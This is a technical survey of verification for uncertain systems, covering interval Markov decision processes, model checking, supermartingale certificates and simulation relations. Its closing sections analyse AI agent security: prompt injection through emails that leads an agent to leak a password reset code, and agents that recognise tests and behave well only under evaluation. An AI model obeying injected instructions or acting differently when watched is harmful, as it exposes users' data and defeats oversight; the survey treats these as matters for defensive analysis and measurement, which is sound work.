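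### Markov decision processes with uncertain transitions

A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. In state $s$ the agent takes action $a$, moves to state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$, and receives the reward $r(s,a,s')$. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, the highest expected total reward from $s$ satisfies the Bellman equation,

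$$V(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big].$$

A robust Markov decision process replaces the single transition function with a set, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest lower expectation. In an interval Markov decision process, the set contains every transition function whose probabilities lie between stated limits, which usually come from counts of past transitions. If nature can pick a distribution for each state and action separately, from a set $C(s,a)$, the equation becomes

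$$V(s)=\max_a\ \min_{P\in C(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}P(s')\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big].$$

Garud Iyengar published this robust Bellman equation in 2005, as did Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui.

Value iteration solves the equation by starting with a guess for $V$, such as 0 everywhere. It computes the right-hand side for every state, then repeats with the result as its next guess. With intervals, the inner minimum is quick to compute. The computer first gives every possible next state its lower limit. It then distributes the remaining probability, starting with the worst state and raising each one to its upper limit before moving to the next worst.

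For example, a drone trying to land might have a steep approach, A, and a slow one, B. Each attempt ends in a landing, a crash, or an aborted approach, and the drone tries again only if it aborts.

| Action | Lands | Crashes | Tries again |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 to 0.95 | 0.01 to 0.10 | 0 to 0.25 |
| B | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0 to 0.02 | the rest |

Landing earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and $\gamma=0.9$. The lower limits for A add up to 0.71. Crashing is the worst result, so we assign it another 0.09, which brings it to its upper limit of 0.10, and assign the remaining 0.20 to trying again. The same procedure for B gives 0.50 for landing, 0.02 for crashing and 0.48 for trying again. If $x$ is the current guess for the value of being in the air, A is worth $0.70+0.18x$ and B is worth $0.50+0.432x$. Starting from 0, the next three guesses are 0.70, 0.826 and 0.857, and later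 ones approach 0.880. A is better in the first two rounds, which look only one or two attempts ahead, and B is better from the third round on. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so less than 1% of the initial error is left after 44 rounds.

The shortcut for the inner minimum matters more when an action has many possible next states. The worst distribution is always at a corner of the permitted set, but the set can have a great many corners. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the number of corners in one family of intervals. With 21 possible next states, the formula gives about 3.9 million corners. Sorting the 21 states by value finds the worst corner without checking the rest.

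### Rectangular sets

A set of transition functions is rectangular if nature's choice for one state and action places no limit on its choices for the others. Intervals have this property. The computer can therefore solve each inner minimum separately, because the worst choices for each state and action always combine into a transition function in the set. The best policy then needs neither memory nor randomness. Under a looser version of rectangularity, nature chooses separately for each state but jointly for all the actions in it, and the best policy may have to randomise, as in Ellsberg's urn.

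*On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) studies how hard it is to compute exact answers when linear inequalities define the sets of probabilities. If nature chooses separately for each state and action, polynomial-time algorithms can find the guaranteed reward of a fixed policy and, when the discount factor is fixed, the best policy. Nobody knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm for the best policy exists when the discount factor may vary, and finding one would settle a long-standing open question about a class of games on graphs.

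Rectangular sets give cautious answers because they ignore connections between transitions. For example, the drone might fly to a clinic and back in a steady wind of unknown strength. The wind slows it on the way out and helps it on the way home, so the two legs succeed with probabilities $1-\theta$ and $0.8+\theta$, where $\theta$ lies between 0 and 0.2. The round trip succeeds with probability $(1-\theta)(0.8+\theta)$, which is never below 0.8. A rectangular model keeps only the two intervals, each from 0.8 to 1, so both legs can have probability 0.8, as if the wind were against the drone both ways. The model therefore guarantees a round-trip success probability of only $0.8\times0.8=0.64$.

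Rectangular models can also hide the value of learning. In an example adapted from Grand-Clément, a robot keeps returning to a junction with two doors, one leading to a reward of 1 and the other to an empty room, and it doesn't know which is which. With $\gamma=0.9$, choosing a door by coin toss at every visit guarantees an expected discounted total of 2.37, while tossing a coin only at the first visit and remembering which door leads to the reward guarantees 4.29.

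That advantage disappears if the designer makes the set convex by allowing any probability between 0 and 1 that the left door leads to the reward. The set then includes an environment in which each door leads to the reward half the time, and memory is useless there. Mixtures are harmless for a single decision, but mixing individual transitions creates an environment that, unlike the original two, redraws the rooms at every visit. A designer who wants the robot to benefit from experience can recompute the intervals as data come in.

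Aryal and colleagues point out that robust Markov decision processes usually assume that the environment doesn't depend on the agent's policy, so Newcomb's problem doesn't fit the framework.

If a model keeps the connections between transitions instead of assuming rectangularity, it is NP-hard even to compute the guaranteed reward of one fixed policy. Grand-Clément's proof, adapted from Joel Goh and colleagues, uses the problem of deciding whether a road map allows a tour that visits each of $n$ cities once and returns home. A traveller moves at random along the roads and earns 1 whenever she is at home. Her guaranteed reward is the lowest total she can expect under any transition probabilities that meet one extra condition: the probabilities of arriving at each city, summed over the cities she could come from, must also equal 1. Under this condition she returns home within $n$ steps on average,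 so her total reward is at least $1/(1-\gamma^n)$. It equals this amount only if she always returns after exactly $n$ steps, which requires a tour. A fast way to compute the guaranteed reward would therefore also be a fast way to find out whether a tour exists.

Particular models with linked transitions may still be easy to solve. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, give another proof of hardness and describe rectangular sets as tractable but conservative. The usual compromise is to enclose the linked set in a rectangular one. The guarantee still holds, but it may be too low to be useful, as the 0.64 for the round trip could be.

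### Specifications and model checking

A limit such as "crash with probability at most 5%" is hard to express as a total reward, because enough successful landings can make up for a crash. Engineers write such limits in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. $\mathbf F$ means "eventually", $\mathbf G$ "always" and $\mathbf U$ "until". With a bound on the probability, the crash limit is

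$$P_{\le 0.05}\,[\mathbf F\ \text{crash}].$$

The formula $P_{\ge0.95}[\neg\text{crash}\ \mathbf U\ \text{landed}]$, called a reach-avoid specification, requires the drone to land without crashing first, with probability at least 0.95. The formula $\mathbf{GF}\ \text{charged}$ requires the drone to recharge infinitely often.

A model checker is a program that decides whether a model satisfies such a formula. *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) lists PRISM and Storm as the two main ones for Markov models. With intervals, a model checker computes a lower and an upper probability. For a fixed policy $\pi$, the upper probability $u(s)$ of ever crashing from state $s$ is 1 if the drone has crashed and 0 if it has landed. In every other state it satisfies

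$$u(s)=\max_{P\in C(s,\pi(s))}\ \sum_{s'}P(s')\,u(s').$$

The lower probability uses a minimum instead.

If the drone repeats the same approach until it lands or crashes, this reduces to simple algebra. Let $f$ be the probability of a crash on each attempt and $g$ that of a landing. The probability $u$ of an eventual crash satisfies $u=f+(1-f-g)u$, so

$$u=\frac{f}{f+g}.$$

For A, this is highest when crashes are as likely as possible and landings as unlikely as possible, which gives $0.10/0.80=0.125$. It is lowest at $0.01/0.96$, about 0.010. For B, the highest value is $0.02/0.52$, about 0.038, and the lowest is 0. Only B meets the 5% limit. B's highest value is almost twice the upper bound of 0.02 for a single attempt because the drone often aborts and has to try again.

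A may still be the safer approach, since its true crash probability could be 0.010 while B's is 0.038, but the available evidence isn't enough to show that A meets the limit. If more test flights lowered the upper bound on A's crash probability per attempt to 0.03, its eventual crash probability would be at most $0.03/0.73$, about 0.041, and A would also meet the limit.

The choice also depends on the specification. Suppose the battery allows three attempts and the aim is to maximise the guaranteed probability of landing. Repeating A guarantees a probability of 0.868, and repeating B guarantees 0.855. Trying B once and then A twice guarantees 0.903, because a first attempt with B rarely ends in a crash and often leaves two more attempts. But this plan's crash probability could be as high as 0.078, which violates the 5% limit.

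Value iteration started from 0 gives 0.10, 0.12 and 0.124 for A's upper crash probability in its first three steps, and it stays below the true value of 0.125 however long it runs. A checker that stopped at 0.124 would wrongly approve A for a limit of 0.1245. Starting from 1 gives 0.30, 0.16 and 0.132, which approach the true value from above, so a careful checker runs both sequences until they are close together.

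The sequence from above can get stuck in models where the system may cycle forever. Bahmani and colleagues fix this by multiplying the upper values by a factor slightly below 1 in each round, which introduces a small error. They also give an exact method. It fixes nature's transition probabilities, finds the best policy against them with a linear program, recomputes nature's worst response to the resulting values, and repeats until nothing changes. On a model with 1,600 states, this method needed about five rounds.

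### When an interval includes zero

For specifications that involve repetition, a checker first translates the formula into an automaton, a machine that reads the sequence of states and tracks what the formula still requires. It then analyses pairs of model and automaton states. In an ordinary Markov decision process, this reduces to computing the probability of reaching certain groups of pairs from which the agent can satisfy the formula with probability 1.

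Bahmani and colleagues show that the reduction also works for intervals if every possible transition has a lower limit above zero. If some lower limits are zero, nature can remove transitions, and the reduction can give the wrong answer. In one of their examples, the agent can satisfy the formula with probability 2/3 but has only a 1/3 probability of reaching a state where success is certain. Checking such a model amounts to solving a game against nature, which is much harder.

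Changing an interval's lower limit from a small positive number to 0 can change the answer completely. If a drone finds its charger with a probability between 0.001 and 0.1 on each attempt, it will eventually find it with probability 1. If the lower limit is 0, the probability could be 0 on every attempt, so the lower probability of ever recharging is 0.

Researchers often avoid the problem by assuming that they know which transitions are possible and replacing each lower limit of zero with a tiny positive number. This is harmless for a crash, because the upper limit still allows for crashes. For the charger it is a strong assumption, because raising the lower limit from zero to one in a billion raises the guaranteed probability from 0 to 1. Bahmani and colleagues note that models learned from experience satisfy the condition, because every transition that has occurred gets a positive probability.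 But such a model can omit transitions that nobody has seen yet, which may include a crash.

The test cases for both algorithms were a drone that had to reach a target in gusty conditions and a spacecraft that had to follow a trajectory. The interval models approximated continuous motion with a finite number of regions. The drone models had 787 to 2,430 states and up to 14.9 million transitions, and the spacecraft models had up to 7,200 states and 6 million transitions. Both algorithms handled all the models on eight processors with 64 gigabytes of memory. Formulas that combined several temporal requirements took the longest. The exact method's running time was comparable to that of value iteration.

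### Checking sets learned from data

A guarantee based on millions of separate intervals learned from data can be very weak. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) shows how to strengthen it when a few unknown quantities determine all the transition probabilities. In one of the paper's models, a Mars rover communicates over two unreliable channels. At a given position, a message arrives with probability $v_1\theta_1+v_2\theta_2$. The weights $v_1$ and $v_2$ are known for each position, but the channel reliabilities $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are not.

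Each interval learned from data then restricts the reliabilities, and so restricts the probabilities at every other position. If messages at one position depend only on the first channel and arrive with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, then $\theta_1$ lies in that range. If a second position weights the channels equally and has an interval from 0.80 to 0.85, then $\theta_2$ must be at least 0.7. At a third position, with weights of 0.25 and 0.75, the probability must lie between 0.75 and 0.925, even if the rover has never been there. If each position's interval were learned separately, the probability at this unvisited position could be anything from 0 to 1.

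The resulting set links transitions in different states, so it isn't rectangular. Schnitzer and colleagues enclose it in three rectangular sets of increasing tightness. The simplest keeps a range for each unknown quantity. A tighter one keeps the narrowest interval for each distinct formula that gives a transition probability. The tightest keeps the exact set of distributions for each state and action and ignores only the links between them.

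They sampled 100,000 runs of each system and built all the sets from the same data, with 99.9% confidence that each set contained the true system. The table gives the lower and upper values that some of these sets imply for the policy that is best in the true system. The value is the probability of meeting a specification for the aircraft and the rover, and the expected reward for the betting games.

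| System | States | Transitions | Separate intervals | Tightened intervals | Exact set for each state and action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 294,458 | 4,285,228 | 0.628–0.920 (11 min) | 0.754–0.850 (15 min) | 0.769–0.838 (74 min) |
| Mars rover | 1,749,083 | 9,591,771 | 0–0.877 (36 min) | 0.599–0.635 (38 min) | over 2 h |
| Betting, medium | 21,006 | 187,730 | 26.4–40.6 (3 s) | 31.1–32.9 (6 s) | 31.1–32.8 (117 s) |
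| Betting, large | 151,556 | 1,846,840 | 13–110 (21 s) | over 2 h | over 2 h |

Tightening the intervals helps most on the rover. Separate intervals guarantee nothing there, while the tightened ones guarantee a success probability of about 0.6 from the same data, with two more minutes of computing. The method reaches its limit on the large betting game, where the computer has to solve two linear programs for each of 185,209 distinct formulas. Keeping only a range for each unknown quantity took 11 minutes on that game and gave bounds of 25.4 and 31.7. But this faster method can do worse than separate intervals, as it did on the aircraft.

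These figures are for a policy that a real user wouldn't know. In a second experiment, the learner used its current set to decide where to explore and then planned with the final set. With the tightest sets, it needed up to ten times fewer runs to reach the same guarantee than with separate intervals.

All of this depends on the formulas being right. If the rover had a third channel that the engineers forgot, the confidence level would be invalid. Wrong formulas can sometimes be detected because they can produce intervals that no values of the unknown quantities satisfy. Correct formulas produce such intervals with a probability of at most 0.1%. But wrong formulas may also fit the data by chance, and the error then goes undetected.

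### Certificates

Many systems have continuous states, such as position and speed, and a neural network controller. One way to verify them is to divide the state space into regions and build an interval model. Another is to look for a certificate, a function that assigns a number to each state and whose properties prove that the controller meets its specification.

For a reach-avoid specification, a certificate $W$ is never negative and has three further properties. It is at most 1 in every starting state and at least $\beta$ in every unsafe state. In every other state outside the goal where $W$ is below $\beta$, its expected value must fall by at least some fixed $\varepsilon>0$ in one step:

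$$\max_{P\in C(s,\pi(s))}E_P[W(s')]\ \le\ W(s)-\varepsilon.$$

The probability that the system reaches the goal without entering an unsafe state is then at least $1-1/\beta$. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) uses a bound of this form for systems in continuous time. Certificates of this kind are called reach-avoid supermartingales because a supermartingale is a quantity whose expected value never rises from one step to the next. If the third condition requires only that $W$ not rise on average, $W$ is a barrier function, and it proves safety but not that the system reaches the goal.

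$W$ starts at no more than 1 and never rises on average, so its average stays at or below 1. If the system enters an unsafe state with probability $q$, those cases alone contribute at least $\beta q$ to the average, so $q$ is at most $1/\beta$. A fixed average decrease also means that the system can't wander forever, because $W$ would eventually have to become negative.

A 5% limit on the crash probability requires $\beta=20$. For the drone, let $W$ be 1 in the air, 0 after a landing and 20 after a crash. After one attempt with B, the expected value of $W$ is at most $0.02\times20+0.48\times1=0.88$, which is 0.12 below its current value, so the certificate is valid. With A, it could be as high as $0.10\times20+0.20=2.2$, so the same $W$ is not a valid certificate. The value after a crash can be at most 26 for B and 8 for A without the expected value rising. These values bound the crash probability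 by 1/26 and 1/8, which are the upper probabilities that the model checker found.

Checking a certificate requires looking only one step ahead from each state, while the crash probability depends on everything that could happen later. Finding a certificate is harder because one function has to satisfy the conditions in all states at once. The best certificate for the drone is the crash probability multiplied by a constant, so finding it means solving the original problem. A failed search doesn't show whether the controller is safe. But it doesn't matter who or what found a certificate as long as the checker is reliable, which is why ARIA, a British research funding agency, wants AI systems to supply certificates with their proposals.

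### Certificates for neural networks

A continuous system has infinitely many states, so a program can't check them one by one. It usually divides the space into small cells, evaluates the condition at one point in each, and leaves a margin for how much the functions could change within the cell. With 100 cells per dimension, a system with two state variables needs 10,000 cells, and one with six needs a trillion.

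Neural networks make the margins harder to calculate. The program has to bound the controller's output over a whole cell, then the possible next states, then the output of the certificate, which is often also a network. Each bound adds slack, and the total can be too large for the program to confirm a real decrease in $W$. The program then has to use smaller cells or reject a valid certificate.

Researchers usually search for neural certificates with a loop that *VeRecycle* (2025) describes as the state of the art. A learner trains a candidate network on sample states, a verifier looks for states where the conditions fail, and the learner adds these counterexamples to its training data. The loop ends when the verifier finds no more counterexamples, which may never happen. The learner can also adjust the controller during the search, as *Training with Hard Constraints* does, to make the system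 easier to certify. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) still calls it challenging to find a neural controller that provably meets complicated reach-avoid requirements, such as steering past many obstacles.

Reinforcement learning might supply candidate certificates with less computation. While it trains a policy, it often estimates the policy's value function, the expected discounted reward from each state. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that, with suitable rewards, this function contains a certificate. They consider requirements of the form "if $A$ happens infinitely often, so does $B$", which can be combined to express any formula in linear temporal logic, the kind of temporal logic used here. For example, $A$ could be "the battery runs low" and $B$ "the drone recharges".

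In their first design, the agent receives a reward of 1 in every step in which $B$ holds or neither $A$ nor $B$ can ever happen again. The certificate is

$$W(s)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-V(s),$$

where the fraction is the highest possible total reward. As the agent gets closer to its next reward, $V$ rises on average and $W$ falls. The certificate may jump back up when $B$ happens, but each time the battery is low and the drone isn't recharging, $W$ must fall on average by a fixed amount. Since it can't fall below zero, the battery can't keep running low forever without a recharge.

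The theorem requires the policy to satisfy the specification with probability 1, and the expected wait for the next reward to be at most $H$ steps whenever $A$ holds without $B$. The guaranteed average decrease is then $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{H-1}$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $H=100$, this is about 0.0037, while the values can be as large as 100. An error of 0.002 in the learned values could therefore make a correct certificate fail the check, and neural networks rarely estimate values that precisely.

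Abate and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their experiments by using a grid world small enough to compute the values exactly. The certificates passed the check, and PRISM independently confirmed the results. They leave learned value functions in large or continuous systems to future work. Their theorem also assumes a single transition function. With a set of transition functions, the average decrease would have to hold for every distribution in the set, and a value function learned under one distribution doesn't ensure that.

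## Simulation as a way to define and test safety

A model checker proves a bound for a model, and the bound holds for a machine only if the model can match everything the machine might do. Computer scientists call such a match a simulation relation. The drone in the tests by Bahmani and colleagues, for example, moves continuously through gusts, so it has to be matched by the models their algorithms checked, which have a finite number of regions. Most engineers use "simulation" to mean running a system in an artificial world to see how it behaves. This produces statistics from a sample of runs, whereas a simulation relation supports proofs about every run.

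### Matching one system with another

A transition system consists of states, some of them initial, and a rule for which states can follow which. Each state has a label, such as "safe" or "unsafe". A simulation relation pairs states of the real system with states of a model and meets three conditions:

1. Every initial state of the real system has a partner among the initial states of the model.
2. Partners have the same label.
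3. If $s$ has the partner $t$ and the real system can move from $s$ to $s'$, then the model can move from $t$ to some partner of $s'$.

For example, a delivery robot might have a battery that holds 100 points. Each delivery uses 5 to 15 points, and the robot recharges fully whenever it has fewer than 20 left. The model has four states: high (50 or more), medium (20 to 50), low (below 20) and flat. A delivery leads from high to high or medium, and from medium to medium or low, while recharging leads from low to high. The model never reaches "flat", because a robot that sets out with at least 20 points returns with at least 5. Because the third condition holds at every step, every run of the robot matches a run of the model, so the real battery never goes flat either.

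The model can also stay at "high" forever, which a real battery can't do. Such extra behaviour never makes a safety proof wrong, but it can prevent a proof. For example, this model can't be used to show that the robot eventually recharges. If the pairing also meets the conditions with the two systems swapped, it is a bisimulation, and the systems have the same labelled runs.

Exact matches are rare for machines with continuous states. *Towards Scalable Synthesis of Stochastic Control Systems* (2016) uses a looser relation from 2007, in which the outputs of matched states may differ by up to $\varepsilon$. If the modelled drone stays at least 2 metres from every wall and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 metres, the real drone stays at least 1.5 metres away.

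For random systems, the third condition has to compare distributions. We can link the random draws of the two systems, for example by giving both the same gust, and ask how often their next states are still partners. *Temporal logic control of general Markov decision processes by approximate policy refinement* (2017) defines an $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ relation, in which outputs differ by at most $\varepsilon$ and the match breaks with probability at most $\delta$ in each step. If the two systems start as partners, then over $N$ steps

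$$P_{\text{real}}(\text{violation})\ \le\ P_{\text{model}}(\text{coming within }\varepsilon\text{ of a violation})+1-(1-\delta)^N.$$

With $\delta=0.001$ and 100 steps, the last part adds 9.5 percentage points, so a small error per step can make a bound useless for a long task.

A weaker relation compares the systems at one moment at a time. *Symbolic control of stochastic systems via approximately bisimilar finite abstractions* (2013) restricts this relation to specifications that can be checked at a single moment. The restriction matters because a drone that is close to its predicted position with probability 0.99 at each moment may still stray at some point in nearly every long flight.

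A designer who plans in the model also has to translate the model's actions into actions of the machine. The 2017 paper does this with an interface function, which picks the machine's action from the model's action and the current states of both. *Verification of general Markov decision processes by approximate similarity relations* (2016) adds a recovery mode, so the controller switches to a backup policy once the machine and the model no longer match.

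### From continuous motion to intervals

Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, describe how to build an interval model of a system whose next state $f(x,a,w)$ depends on its state $x$, the action $a$ and a random disturbance $w$. A program first divides the state space into regions and counts a region as unsafe if any point in it is unsafe. It then divides the possible disturbances into cells $c$ with known probabilities $P_W(c)$. For each region $s$, action $a$ and cell $c$, it computes $\mathrm{Reach}(s,a,c)$, the set of all points the system can reach in one step. The limits on the probability of moving from $s$ to a region $r$ are

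$$\underline P(s,a,r)=\sum_{c:\ \mathrm{Reach}(s,a,c)\subseteq r}P_W(c),\qquad \overline P(s,a,r)=\sum_{c:\ \mathrm{Reach}(s,a,c)\cap r\neq\emptyset}P_W(c).$$

The lower limit counts the disturbances that must take the system into $r$, and the upper limit counts those that might.

A short induction shows why a bound for this model also holds for the machine. For a fixed policy that uses one action in each region, let $p_k(x)$ be the true probability of a failure within $k$ steps from the point $x$, and let $u_k(s)$ be the interval model's upper probability from the region $s$ that contains $x$. With no steps left, both are 1 in a failure state, and $p_0$ is 0 elsewhere. If $p_{k-1}\le u_{k-1}$ everywhere, then

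$$p_k(x)\ \le\ \sum_{r}P(r\mid x)\,u_{k-1}(r)\ \le\ \max_{Q\in C(s)}\sum_r Q(r)\,u_{k-1}(r)=u_k(s).$$

The second inequality holds because the true probabilities $P(r\mid x)$ lie within the intervals, which define the set $C(s)$.

A drone flies down a corridor with a wall 1.5 metres to either side of the centre line. Each second the drone halves its offset $x$ from the line, and a gust pushes it sideways by an amount $w$, uniform between −1 and 1 metre, so $x_{t+1}=0.5x_t+w_t$. Two regions are enough for a rough model, and the exact limits are easy to work out.

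| From | To near (under 1 m) | To far (1 to 1.5 m) | To a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.75 to 1 | 0 to 0.25 | 0 |
| Far | 0.625 to 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 to 0.125 |

For a drone that starts near the line, the upper probability of a crash is 0 after one second, 0.031 after two and 0.0625 after three. The actual probability that a drone starting exactly on the line crashes within three seconds is 1/192, or about 0.5%. The bound is higher partly because it covers every starting point in the region, and partly because it allows for the drone always being at the worst point of its current region. Cutting each region in half lowers the bound for the innermost one to 0.023.

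An older method uses one representative point for each region and tracks the error separately. If the next-step probabilities from any point in a region differ from those of its representative by at most $\eta$ in total variation, then the failure probability over $k$ steps is off by at most $k\eta$. With representatives at 0.5 and 1.25 metres, the corridor model gives a crash probability of 0.017 over three seconds. The error can be as large as $3\times0.125=0.375$, so the guaranteed bound is 0.39, more than six times the bound from intervals. The interval bound is lower because it counts uncertainty only where it could lead to a crash. *StocHy* (2019), a software tool for such problems, can reduce the error by repeatedly splitting the regions where it is largest.

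Intervals still allow behaviour that the real system can't produce. An example by Gracia and Lahijanian has six regions in a row and five equally likely disturbance cells, each of which takes the system into one of two neighbouring regions. No cell is certain to lead to a particular region, so the lower limit on each region's probability is 0. The interval model therefore permits a distribution that gives regions 5 and 6 probability 0, although the fifth disturbance cell always leads to one of them. Gracia and Lahijanian instead assign probability 1/5 to each pair of neighbours and allow any division of that probability within the pair. They prove that, for the same regions and cells, this model's sets of distributions are never larger than those of the interval model. Their model needs extra memory to record the groups of regions.

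*Robustly Complete Finite-State Abstractions for Verification of Stochastic Systems* (2022) shows that, for any small disturbance of the system, there is an interval model whose range of probabilities contains the true probability and fits within the range of the slightly disturbed system. This gives some reassurance that refinement works. But with many state variables there are too many regions, just as there are too many cells for neural certificates.

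All of this assumes the engineers know how the system moves. If they don't know the distribution of the disturbances, they can estimate the intervals from sampled flights, with a confidence level. If the motion is nonlinear and unknown, Bahmani and colleagues' method also needs a limit on how fast the dynamics change from point to point. Allowing for the fastest permitted change enlarges the reachable sets and can add unobserved transitions with lower limits of zero. Such transitions make repeated tasks hard to verify.

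An interval model usually yields a single policy, and changing that policy loses the guarantee. In *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization*, Riccardi, Badings and colleagues (2026) attach a set of control inputs to each action of the model. In their running example, a car with noisy steering has to reach a corner of a field while avoiding obstacles, with probability at least 0.9. During the drive, an optimiser picks the permitted inputs that use the least effort. If it finds no solution, the car can use any input in the set and the guarantee still holds. Their proof uses an alternating simulation relation, in which the real car must be able to imitate the model's actions and the model must account for every random effect on the car.

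### A test on trained neural networks

*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) applied the method to small neural networks already trained by reinforcement learning. The networks choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state, while the environment responds predictably. For each region, a solver finds lower and upper limits on the probability of each action. If the limits differ by more than a chosen threshold, the program splits the region. To save time, it can also merge a new region into an earlier one that contains it.

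| Task | Steps | Threshold | Shape of regions | Merging | Bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 20 | 0.1 | Rectangles | yes | 0.63 | 30 |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | 0.1 | Rectangles | no | 0.006 | 91 |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | 0.1 | Octagons | yes | 0 | 33 |
| Cruise control | 7 | 0.5 | Rectangles | yes | 0.62 | 29 |
| Cruise control | 7 | 0.33 | Octagons | no | 0.031 | 152 |
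| Inverted pendulum | 6 | 0.5 | Rectangles | yes | 0.057 | 71 |

In the first task, an agent hits a ball with a paddle and fails if the ball stops bouncing. The analysis with octagons proves that the agent never fails within 20 steps, so the bound of 0.63 came entirely from rectangles that overlapped the unsafe states. A high bound may therefore come from a poor model of a safe policy rather than from an unsafe policy, and telling the two apart takes more computing. The computing limits are severe. The networks had two hidden layers of at most 64 neurons, and the horizons in the table are typically the longest that the program could check within three hours.

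### Comparing an agent with a harmless reference

Nobody has a list of regions to check for language-model agents, but comparing two systems can still define what counts as safe. An agent that reads emails may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in one of them, which is known as prompt injection. Forbidding the attacker's emails from having any influence would be too strict, because a calendar assistant should answer strangers who ask for a meeting.

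*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same monitor on its tool calls but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if, whenever an attacker can use an injection to tell apart two values of the user's data, the attacker could also tell them apart with the reference agent. If an injected instruction makes the real agent send the user's calendar, the agent passes, because a genuine meeting request would have made the reference agent reveal the calendar too. If the instruction makes it send a password reset code, it fails, because no email would make the reference agent send the code.

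The proofs use simulation relations to match runs step by step, and Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs, has verified them. One theorem shows that a monitor makes every plan relatively secure if it permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call by the time the agent first reads untrusted text. The theorem covers an attacker who sees the content and order of messages, and it assumes that each injection causes a single call and that the model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance. The definition of relative security doesn't require the agent to be useful, so a monitor that blocks every call satisfies it. The definition also requires a plan that exists before the agent reads anything untrusted, so it doesn't cover agents whose language model chooses every call as it goes along.

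*AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies a related definition of security from cryptography to an agent that looks up private records. In the definition's real world, the agent can read the whole database, and fixed software around it encrypts or blocks what it sends out. In the ideal world, a simulator takes the agent's place. It can run the agent's code, but a request for any record the adversary isn't allowed to see returns nothing. The agent is secure if the adversary can't tell the two worlds apart, because the simulator could then have produced whatever the adversary learns from the real agent using only permitted records.

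The adversary writes the agent's input and also chooses the random bits the language model uses to pick its words, so the definition covers the worst text the model could produce. The surrounding software has to track where an answer came from. For example, suppose Alice may see her own salary and Bob's but not Charlie's, and she asks for her own salary if Charlie earns more than 100,000 and for Bob's otherwise. She may see either number, but which one she gets would tell her whether Charlie earns more than 100,000. The software therefore encrypts the answer so that only someone entitled to see all three salaries can read it.

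In tests on 914 scenarios, the agents reasoned correctly in at least 84% but kept the data private in all of them, because privacy didn't depend on the model's reasoning. But the definition covers only the disclosure of data, so an agent could meet it and still delete the database. *MAGIQ* (2026) uses an ideal world and a simulator for protocols through which several agents communicate. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, 2026) covers confidentiality, integrity and availability together, but defines them through a game that an attacker tries to win, without a simulator. A real-versus-ideal definition of harmless behaviour in general would require specifying an ideal agent, which is much harder than specifying a database with permissions.

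### What failure-free test runs show

When no one can construct a simulation relation, developers can run the agent in an artificial world and count failures. If it fails with probability $p$ in each independent run, it gets through $n$ runs without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives a 95% upper confidence limit of

$$p\ \le\ 1-0.05^{1/n}\ \approx\ \frac{3}{n}.$$

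After 300 runs without a failure, the upper limit on an agent's failure rate is about 1%. Showing that an agent fails less than once in a million runs takes about three million runs without a failure.

The limit applies to the simulator. If the distribution of complete runs in the real world is within total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of the simulator's, then

$$p_{\text{real}}\ \le\ p_{\text{sim}}+\varepsilon\ \le\ 1-0.05^{1/n}+\varepsilon.$$

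With $n=300$ runs and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the limit on the highest failure probability in a total variation ball around the simulator is about 6%. More runs in the same simulator can lower this limit to 5% but no further.

The distance has to be measured over a whole run because errors accumulate. If the simulator's response to each action is off by 0.001 per step, the simulated and real distributions of 100-step runs can differ by up to 0.095. Developers rarely know $\varepsilon$, and estimating it requires real-world data, including data from the rare situations in which failures are likely. The alternative is to argue from physics or engineering that the simulator includes everything that matters. That may be true for a bouncing ball, but it is unlikely to be true for a hospital.

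### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass 300 runs and then fail in use. The 6% bound covers such an agent if $\varepsilon$ is correct, because the agent can exploit only differences that exist between tests and real use. If an agent can easily tell tests from real use, $\varepsilon$ is large.

Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness and often measure it by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use. A score of 0.5 is chance. If the two kinds of transcript are within total variation distance $\varepsilon$, no judge can score above

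$$1-\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{2}.$$

In 2025, Needham and colleagues tested nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) gives their best scores as 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents using tools. These scores imply distances of at least 0.42 and 0.68. With $\varepsilon=0.42$, even a perfect test record would leave a bound of 42%. This is a worst case because it assumes that the agent fails whenever a difference allows it to. Many of the differences between the transcripts may be harmless, such as differences in topic or style.

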